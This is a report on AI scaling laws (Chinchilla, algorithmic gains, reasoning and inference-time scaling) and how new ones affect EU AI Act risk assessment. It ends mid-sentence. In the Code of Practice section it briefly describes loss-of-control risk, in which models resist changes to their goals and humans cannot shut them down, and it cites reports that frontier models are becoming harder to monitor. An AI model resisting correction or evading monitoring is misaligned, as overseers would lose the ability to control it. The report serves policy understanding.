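# How newly discovered scaling laws change forecasts of frontier AI capabilities and assessments of systemic risk

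## Scaling laws and the European rules that mention them

A scaling law is a regular relationship between an AI model's performance and factors such as its size, its data or the computation it uses. Developers use scaling laws to plan their spending, because a curve fitted to the results of small, cheap models gives an estimate of how a large, expensive one will perform. Forecasters and people who assess the risk of large-scale harm use the same curves to estimate what the most advanced models will be able to do in a year or two.

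These uses all assume that the curve stays where it is. Sometimes a developer finds a new scaling law, and the same computers can then produce a more capable model than the old forecasts predicted. A Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act defines "scaling law" and includes scaling laws among the things that companies report to the regulator. The question is what a forecaster, the company that develops the model (the "provider" in the Act) and the regulator should each do when someone finds a new one.

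### Training, inference and loss

A large language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions, called parameters. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. The training data is mostly text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage of training, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a stretch of text. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

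The usual measure of prediction error is the loss. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is about 2.30 if that probability was one in ten, 0.69 if it was one in two, and zero if the model was certain and right. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text that the model did not see in training. This average cannot fall to zero because language is not fully predictable. Many names could follow "She was born in", and no amount of training would let the model always predict which one an author chose. The floor is the error that even a perfect predictor would have.

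Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the AI Act's definition, which covers any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store fractions and very large numbers. Multiplying two such numbers takes one FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that training a standard language model takes six FLOP per parameter for each training token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

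After pre-training, the model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, the developer turns it into one by training it on examples of good answers and, increasingly, through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the developer's software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Inference is the use of the finished model, and as a rule of thumb it takes two FLOP per parameter for each token. The same 100-billion-parameter model therefore uses around 2 × 10^14 FLOP on an answer of a thousand tokens. If it first reasons for a hundred thousand tokens, it uses about a hundred times as much, although its training compute is unchanged.

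### What a power law predicts

Many scaling laws for loss take the form of a power law. If C is the training compute and L the loss, then

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where E is the floor, A sets the starting height of the curve and α, the exponent, sets how quickly the loss falls towards the floor. Suppose that α is 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.05), which is 0.89, so that part falls by about 11%. The next tenfold increase takes another 11% off what is left.

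| Increase in training compute | Share of the loss above the floor that remains |
| --- | --- |
| 10 times | 89% |
| 100 times | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% |

Halving the reducible error thus takes about a million times the compute. Each time compute grows by the same factor, this error falls by the same percentage, so plotting error against compute with both axes logarithmic gives a straight line, which is tempting to extend.

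Scaling laws are fitted to data, so there is no mathematical guarantee that the next model will follow them. Researchers train a series of models of different sizes, record the loss of each, and choose the values of E, A and α that bring the curve closest to the points. The curve fits over the range they tested, but small errors in the fit grow beyond it. The floor, E, is especially hard to estimate because nobody observes it directly.

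Suppose a model has a loss of 2.70. One analyst estimates a floor of 1.70 and an exponent of 0.05; another estimates a floor of 2.00 and an exponent of about 0.071. With ten times the compute, both predict a loss of 2.59, and their predictions differ by less than 0.003, which ordinary noise between training runs could hide. With a million times the compute, the first predicts 2.20 and the second 2.26. That gap amounts to a tenfold disagreement about the compute needed to reach 2.26, because the first analyst expects that loss with only a hundred thousand times the compute.

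Anyone who extends such a curve assumes that it has the right shape and that developers will keep building models much as they built those in the sample, with similar data, training methods and use of the finished model. A new scaling law can undermine the second assumption even if the first is correct.

### What counts as a scaling law under the Code

The Code of Practice uses the term "scaling law" more loosely than a researcher fitting power laws would. The glossary in its Safety and Security Chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, defines a scaling law as "a systematic relationship" between the performance of an AI model or system and some variable that bears on its development or use. Examples of the variable are size and the amount of time, data or computational resources "used in training or inference".

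Under the Code's definition, a company that discovers how to get better answers by having a model reason for longer during use has found a scaling law, even if it uses no additional training compute. The definition also covers AI systems, meaning a model together with the software around it, so a regular gain from running many copies of a model side by side would probably qualify too. The definition introduces its list of variables with "such as", so variables not on the list can also count.

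The term "performance" is just as broad, and could mean loss, a score on a coding test or the rate at which a model completes simulated cyberattacks. The glossary does not require a power law, or define how many data points make a relationship "systematic" or over what range it must hold. This breadth helps a regulator, since a definition tied to pre-training loss would have gone out of date as soon as developers began to get large gains outside pre-training. But it also means that two careful companies could look at the same internal plot of four points on a rising line and disagree about whether they have a scaling law or a promising result.

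The rest of the chapter suggests that the definition is meant to cover inference. Under one of its recitals (introductory statements that guide interpretation), signatories assessing a model's risks should consider the computing resources they can reasonably foresee being available at inference time.

### Models with systemic risk

The Code exists because of the AI Act, which places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. These models can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. Providers have heavier duties for a smaller class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. In its plain-language guidance, the European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

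Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. The first is if suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The second is if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

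High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the frontier, as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A scaling discovery that makes one company's next model much better therefore also raises the standard for every other company's models. But the amount of training compute above which a model is presumed to have these capabilities stays the same until the Commission changes it.

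Article 55 of the Act places additional duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, is short and general and does not mention scaling laws.

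The Code fills in the detail. Whatever else a signatory finds when it looks for risks in its model, it must consider four specified systemic risks:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: the model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by making them accessible to people who previously lacked the skill.
2. Loss of control: humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
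3. Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
4. Harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Scaling laws bear differently on the Code's four risks. The risks from weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation depend largely on what a model enables people to do, and one could conceivably plot that ability against compute. Loss of control also depends on abilities, but the Code traces it to misalignment with human intent and resistance to changes in a model's goals as well. Even a well-fitted curve for test scores does not directly measure these tendencies.

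### The legal standing of the Code

The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security Chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. The experts who chaired the drafting of that chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

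Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the Code an adequate tool for showing compliance and says signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they used other methods. Its list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Meta is not on the list, and an explainer by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET (2025), reported that the company had said it would not sign.

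Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the Act until a harmonised standard is available. It reserves the "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company complies, for those that follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. CSET therefore went further than Article 55 when it wrote that the Code offers this presumption. The European Parliament's research service reads the Act the same way as this report in *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated in October 2026, and adds that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. For now the Code is the main practical route to demonstrating compliance, but the Commission can still find that a signatory has fallen short.

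A provider that does not sign the code of practice must show the Commission that it meets its obligations by other adequate means. Article 55 does not mention scaling laws, so such a provider has made no specific promise to report one. The Commission could still argue that a risk assessment is inadequate if it omits a discovery that changes what the model, or the next one, can do. That argument seems reasonable, but it relies on a general duty, which is less definite than what a signatory has accepted.

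### When the rules apply

The obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. New models had to comply from that day, while providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older ones comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. During that year its AI Office, which supervises the providers, received information and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them.

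The Act's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request technical documentation, run its own evaluations and demand corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), and the Commission can fine providers. A July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes software for hiring and credit decisions. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

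The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a press report that by November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

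Powers to ask questions help only if the regulator knows what to ask. When the Code came out, the chairs of its safety chapter complained that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan the frontier of AI development, and they called for a dedicated foresight unit. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Office presented a review of technological developments to the Act's Advisory Forum, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. But such a review can draw only on what outsiders can observe and what companies disclose, and a developer that finds a better way to turn compute into capability has strong commercial reasons to keep it secret.

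## How a new scaling law gets more capability from the same compute

A developer can try to get a better model from its existing computers in three ways. It can divide the same compute differently between model size and training data. It can change the method, for instance with a new network design, so that the same compute produces a lower loss. Or it can find a new use for compute, as developers did when they got reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. The division between size and data has the best-documented history, which includes two mistakes relevant to forecasting from a fitted curve.

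### More parameters or more data

Under the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, a compute budget fixes the product of parameters and training tokens but not the split between them. With 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a developer could train a model with a trillion parameters on 100 billion tokens or one with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues studied how best to split training compute between model size and data. They trained transformers, the network design behind almost all current language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the training compute, and the best amount of data as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use about 1.9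 times as many tokens. Large models learned more from each token, so the best use of compute was to build a very large model and stop training it early.

Developers accordingly made their models larger without training them on much more data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

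Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split between model size and data in three ways. In one, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each, giving smaller models more tokens so that the total compute stayed the same. For each budget, the final loss was lowest at an intermediate model size, which was the best size for that budget. As the budget grew, the best model size and the best amount of data grew at nearly the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for a model roughly three times as large, trained on roughly three times as much data.

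Their third method fits one formula to all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is again the floor. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from the limited amount of training text.

The formula gives the best split of compute between model size and tokens. With compute fixed at C = 6ND, a larger model means fewer tokens, so the second term shrinks while the third grows. The total is lowest when a × A / N^a equals b × B / D^b. The best N therefore grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, both grow as the square root of compute. With the best split at every budget, the formula becomes a power law in compute alone, with exponent ab/(a+b).

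### Gopher against Chinchilla

To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Their published coefficients, before rounding, are E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849. These give a predicted loss of 1.6934 + 0.0532 + 0.2206 = 1.967 for Gopher and 1.6934 + 0.0852 + 0.1423 = 1.921 for Chinchilla. Most of Gopher's predicted loss above the floor of 1.6934 came from training on too little text. Chinchilla's smaller size added 0.032 to the predicted loss, but its extra data reduced it by 0.078.

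| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Predicted loss, published coefficients | 1.967 | 1.921 |
| Predicted loss, corrected coefficients | 2.000 | 1.974 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
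| BIG-bench (average over 62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla used 17% more compute by the rule of thumb, although Hoffmann and colleagues treat the budgets as equal. The extra compute alone would reduce the error above the floor by only 2% or 3%, while the formula predicts a 17% reduction.

A small difference in loss, 0.046, came with large gains in test scores. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and on all but four of the BIG-bench tasks. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters had predicted on average that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed that score in March 2022, with no more compute than an existing model.

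The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the split, because Chinchilla also had a slightly different mix of data, a different tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) and a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). The comparison also covers only one large run of each model. But the result agrees with the prediction from the 400 smaller models, and the gains are broad. Chinchilla also takes less compute to use, about a quarter of what Gopher needs for each token it reads or writes.

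### Why the two teams disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all its runs, so a loss measured partway through, while the learning rate was still high, was worse than that of a shorter run that had lowered its rate fully. This made training on less data look less effective than it was, which Hoffmann and colleagues say helped lead Kaplan's team to favour model size over data. They also noted that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

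Later work put more weight on how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embedding, the table that turns each token into numbers, because the curves were cleaner without it. One of its smallest models, with two layers and a width of 128, has about 6.4 million parameters in the embedding and only 0.4 million in the rest of the network. In a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the embedding is only about 5% of the total. Leaving out the embedding therefore makes small models look far smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to rise more steeply with compute than it does.

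Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced the gap to this omission combined with the small size of the models. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found a related error in counting the last layer's compute, as well as an overly long warm-up at the start of training and poor tuning. Porian and colleagues also note that Pearce and Song got Hoffmann's result in small experiments without lowering the learning rate, which is evidence against Hoffmann's explanation.

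The formula from the Chinchilla paper also had a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a published chart by reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. The published coefficients fitted these points badly and implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 and the Chinchilla paper's two other methods supported 20. The reported confidence interval was so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify, and the Chinchilla team had probably done fewer than 500.

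Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit because it averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print added to the error by inflating the data term by about 13% at a typical dataset size.

The corrected coefficients, E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, bring the best ratio back to around 20 training tokens per parameter. The practical advice therefore held, even though the formula most people had copied had incorrect coefficients. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the advice robust. The form of the equation could still be improved. *Skaling* (2026) reports a rival formula whose error in predicting larger models, on one collection of training runs, was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, though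 the two did about equally well on the most distant predictions.

Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only if the goal is the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Developers deliberately train some small models on far more data than that because small models are cheap to run, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### What the better split was worth

Researchers usually express the value of a discovery as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) describes how to calculate it. If a model trained with compute C and the new technique performs as well as a model without the technique is estimated to perform with compute C', the gain is C' / C.

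Suppose a developer in 2022 had kept to 300 billion training tokens, as the field was doing, and enlarged Gopher until it matched Chinchilla's predicted loss. With the published coefficients, the model would have needed over 400 times as many parameters, and so over 400 times the compute. With the corrected coefficients, it would have needed about 8 times as many. The published figure is so high because that formula predicts little further improvement from enlarging a model trained on 300 billion tokens. The two formulas differ by only about 0.02 in how much lower they predict Chinchilla's loss to be than Gopher's, but they differ fiftyfold in how much compute they imply the discovery saved.

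A fairer comparison lets the old-style developer follow Kaplan's advice as its budget grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for this case and estimates that the Chinchilla split saved a factor of 3.7 in compute at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That estimate uses the rounded version of the published coefficients, which fits worst. The corrected coefficients give about 2.4. At 10^25 FLOP, the rounded coefficients give roughly 46 and the corrected ones roughly 17. The right figure is uncertain, but with either set of coefficients the saving is small on a small budget and grows much larger as the budget increases.

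### A constant saving or a steeper curve

Many better methods have the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, describes this as shifting the curve of capability against compute to the left. If a method needs only a third of the compute for the same results, a laboratory with 10^22 FLOP gets the results it would have had with 3 × 10^22, and one with 10^26 gets those of 3 × 10^26. With an exponent of 0.05, the error above the floor falls by about 5% for both. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers, seems to be one such method. It helped the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still in common use, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

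Other methods change the exponent, so loss falls more steeply and the saving grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues found this when comparing the transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design it replaced. They trained small models of both kinds, assumed that loss could not fall below 1.9, and fitted the loss above that level as 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and 86.2 × C^(−0.093) for the transformer. Setting the two expressions equal shows how much less compute the transformer needs to reach the same loss.

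| Compute spent on the LSTM | Compute the transformer needs for the same loss | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^16 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP | 7 times |
| 10^19 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^17 FLOP | 49 times |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.0 × 10^19 FLOP | 340 times |

Every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the saving. The same published idea would therefore give a university group in the first row a useful improvement and a company in the last row a much larger one.

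The last two rows are extrapolations. The largest transformers in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and all the final runs fitted into three days on eight graphics processors. The saving grew within the measured range, from 7.9 times at a loss of 3.4 above the floor to 29 times at 2.5, but its size at 10^22 FLOP is much less certain. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the methods they counted gave a total gain of 3,360 times at 2023 budgets. When they varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, that estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large transformers but have done little similar work on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

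Other estimates do not settle the size of the transformer's gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed historical models rather than running experiments, and put the gain at about 7 times. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same paper for a gain of 60 times.

When the slopes differ, the size of the gain also depends on how it is defined. Gundlach and colleagues start from the compute spent on the old method, which gives the 49 in the table for 10^19 FLOP. Davidson starts from the compute spent on the new method, which gives about 220, because a transformer trained with 10^19 FLOP matches an LSTM trained with about 220 times as much. Both numbers follow from the same two curves, but a forecaster who combines one paper's gain with the other's definition will be wrong by a factor of more than four.

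Gundlach and colleagues also tested the choice of optimiser and smaller changes made to transformers since 2017. Most of these saved less than a factor of two, and together they barely altered the exponent. Multiplying the individual savings, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives 21.7, but all the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla split account for 88% of the total gain they reconstruct for 2023. If that is right, progress in training methods depends heavily on rare discoveries whose value grows with compute, and the average rate of past progress is a poor guide to when the next one will come.

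Such discoveries are also hard to recognise early. The two fitted curves, extended to lower compute, cross near 10^13 FLOP, and below that point the LSTM would look like the better design. A company that tests a new idea only on tiny models might discard one that would have improved a large model. An outside researcher who reads about the idea but lacks the budget to test it on a large model might underestimate it.

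### Experts and scarce data

The Chinchilla formula describes dense models, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many developers now use a mixture of experts, a network that contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. The model can have far more parameters without a matching increase in compute, so the six-FLOP rule applies only to the parameters each token uses. Gundlach and colleagues took their estimate that this roughly halves the compute needed from earlier studies and did not test it themselves. They leave open whether newer recipes, which increase the number of experts as the model grows, change the slope.

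The formula also assumes a steady supply of fresh text. Hoffmann's team trained on less than one full pass through its data, so its runs give no direct evidence about the effect of training on the same text several times. Demand for text rises quickly under the equal-growth rule. The team projected that a dense trillion-parameter model would need 21 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer that cannot find enough text may have to repeat some of it or build a larger model than the rule recommends, and the fitted curve then predicts the result poorly.

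Selecting training text more carefully can reduce the compute needed, and it might change the slope of the scaling law too. Gundlach and colleagues cite one large comparison that claimed a tenfold reduction for a newly assembled dataset, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. They also cite work in which loss fell faster than any power law when researchers could discard uninformative examples well enough. It is unclear how far that result carries over to the largest language models, and Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the data in their own experiments.

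### Improving a model after training

The discoveries described so far change how developers train a model from the start. Other techniques improve a model that has already been trained. Davidson and colleagues collected published results for these techniques and converted them into compute-equivalent gains, meaning the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than fivefold on the benchmark tested, and some had a gain of more than twentyfold. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

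| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Access to a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
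| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 in science, over 67 in maths | 10% | unchanged |
| Training on human examples and ratings | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

The estimate for the trained checker, for example, comes from comparing two models on one test. A 6-billion-parameter model with the checker beat a 175-billion-parameter model without it, even though the larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. On that test, adding the checker therefore helped at least as much as a 26-fold increase in training compute.

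These numbers can overstate how much the techniques help. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the researchers who tested the techniques may have chosen benchmarks that flattered them. Some of the larger models in the comparisons had been trained on too little data for their size, which made extra compute look less useful and the techniques look better. When Davidson and colleagues checked step-by-step prompting on newer models, the gains were smaller. A very high figure can also just mean that more training does little for a particular test, which is probably why following instructions scored 3,900. For agents, programs that let a model take actions and use its own earlier results, the measure often doesn't apply at all, because no amount of extra training would let the model do the task alone.

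The figures come from models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations, and several of the techniques have since become standard. Multiplying the table's gains together and applying the result to a current model would therefore double-count the gains it already includes. The closest newer measurement is in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), which estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training to match o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on three science and mathematics benchmarks.

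A single gain of this kind is only one measurement and doesn't establish a scaling law. Davidson and colleagues describe a result closer to a scaling law in AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs for each problem and submits a few. A 300-million-parameter version that wrote a million candidates per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter version that wrote a thousand, although the larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. The developer could therefore improve results by increasing the number of attempts, without further training.

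### Why existing models can improve so quickly

Whether a discovery can improve an existing model depends on what it changes. Model size and network design are fixed once training is well under way, so a developer that finds a better design usually has to start again. The Chinchilla result is a partial exception, because DeepMind could have continued training Gopher. According to the corrected formula, another 240 billion tokens would have lowered Gopher's loss to Chinchilla's. That would have taken about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 70% of the compute needed to train Chinchilla from scratch, and the resulting model would have needed four times as much compute to run as Chinchilla.

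Post-training techniques start from the parameters the developer already has. If pre-training took 90 days, post-training with 0.1% of that compute on the same machines would take about two hours, and with 1% it would take less than a day. The real delay is longer because people have to invent the technique, gather examples and test the result. One of the checkers that Davidson and colleagues describe relied on 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps. But once the technique works, the developer can apply it to all its suitable models without waiting for the next large training run. A change in prompting or in the surrounding software needs no training, and users can have it the same day.

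People outside the company that trained a model can also improve its performance. Anyone who can send it prompts can try new prompting methods or build an agent around it, and anyone with a copy of the parameters can train it further. A test score from release day therefore reflects both the model and the techniques its testers used. With the same parameters, the model may do considerably better a few months later, after someone else finds a better way to use it.

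## Scaling with reinforcement learning and inference compute

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad. Accuracy rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) in one chart, and with the compute the finished model used on each problem in the other. Both sets of points lay close to a straight line when compute was plotted on a logarithmic axis. Developers had found two inputs besides pre-training parameters and tokens that they could increase with fairly regular results.

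### How a model learns to reason at length

Reinforcement learning of the kind behind o1 needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as a maths question with a known result or a coding task with a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the checker gives each attempt a reward, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a common version of the method, the training program subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward. If 4 out of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts score +0.75 and the others −0.25. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the incorrect attempts less likely, and the updated model moves on to new problems.

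If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A developer therefore needs problems the model sometimes solves, and harder ones as it improves.

The checker in this example looks only at the final answer, so it does not reward long reasoning directly. But an attempt in which the model notices a mistake and goes back is more likely to end with the right answer, so training makes such habits more common. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first one failed. These habits all take tokens, and Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had to keep attempts from growing too long, which they did by inserting a sentence telling the model that its time was up.

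OpenAI did not publish its training recipe, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek first applied RL to an existing base model and got R1-Zero, which reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, the company trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before applying RL. It then trained the model on selected outputs and other material, including writing, and finished with a second round of RL to make it more helpful and less harmful.

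Khatri and colleagues report that the RL for R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), or 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute. A company with a good base model could therefore add this kind of reasoning with relatively little extra compute. The four months between o1 and DeepSeek's release also show that OpenAI's lead was short, although DeepSeek may have started before o1 appeared and taken longer than four months to do the work.

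### Longer reasoning, more attempts and better selection

The simplest way to spend inference compute is to let the model reason for longer. Another is to let it try the same problem many times. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 5%, 64 attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success. If p is zero, more attempts never help.

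Someone still has to find the correct attempt among the others. For a program, running tests may be enough. For a maths question, the developer can take the most common final answer, which works even if most attempts are wrong, provided that they are wrong in different ways. A separate model trained to score answers can also choose. OpenAI's AIME results show the effect of each method:

| Model | One answer | Most common of 64 answers | Best of 1,000, chosen by a trained scorer |
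| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | not reported |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 93% |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. This is probably because o1 often repeated the same mistakes across attempts, and voting cannot remove a mistake that most attempts share.

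OpenAI tested a version of o1 that had extra programming training on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The model scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, with OpenAI's selection method choosing which of its programs to submit. Choosing them at random would have given 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. It could write gold-medal solutions, but OpenAI's selection method could not reliably identify them.

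A month before o1 appeared, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied how far inference compute could replace model size. The best way to use inference compute depended on the problem's difficulty. By adapting the method to each problem, they matched the results of choosing the best of many attempts while using less than a quarter of the compute. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, extra inference compute let it beat a model 14 times as large when both used the same total compute.

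*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a model with 1 billion parameters could beat one with 405 billion on a set of maths problems. The best method of using inference compute varied with the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared methods on eight open models and found that none was best in every case, although results improved steadily with the compute budget when they used the best method for each type of model. An inference scaling law therefore describes a model combined with a particular inference method, and a better method can shift the curve.

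Epoch AI estimates that reasoning gave o1 a compute-equivalent gain of about ten, with a range from 1 to 100. It also compared two Claude models, assuming that the newer one was the older one with added reasoning training. In that comparison, RL and longer thinking contributed about equally, which would mean roughly a factor of three each in a tenfold gain. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement. Benchmarks also favour questions with clear answers, which are easy to use in RL, so the average gain on everyday work is probably smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* notes that overall progress did speed up at about this time.

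### How well RL curves predict

The lines on o1's charts had to bend eventually, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out how such curves behave. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems, and every 100 steps they measured its pass rate, the share of correct attempts, on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

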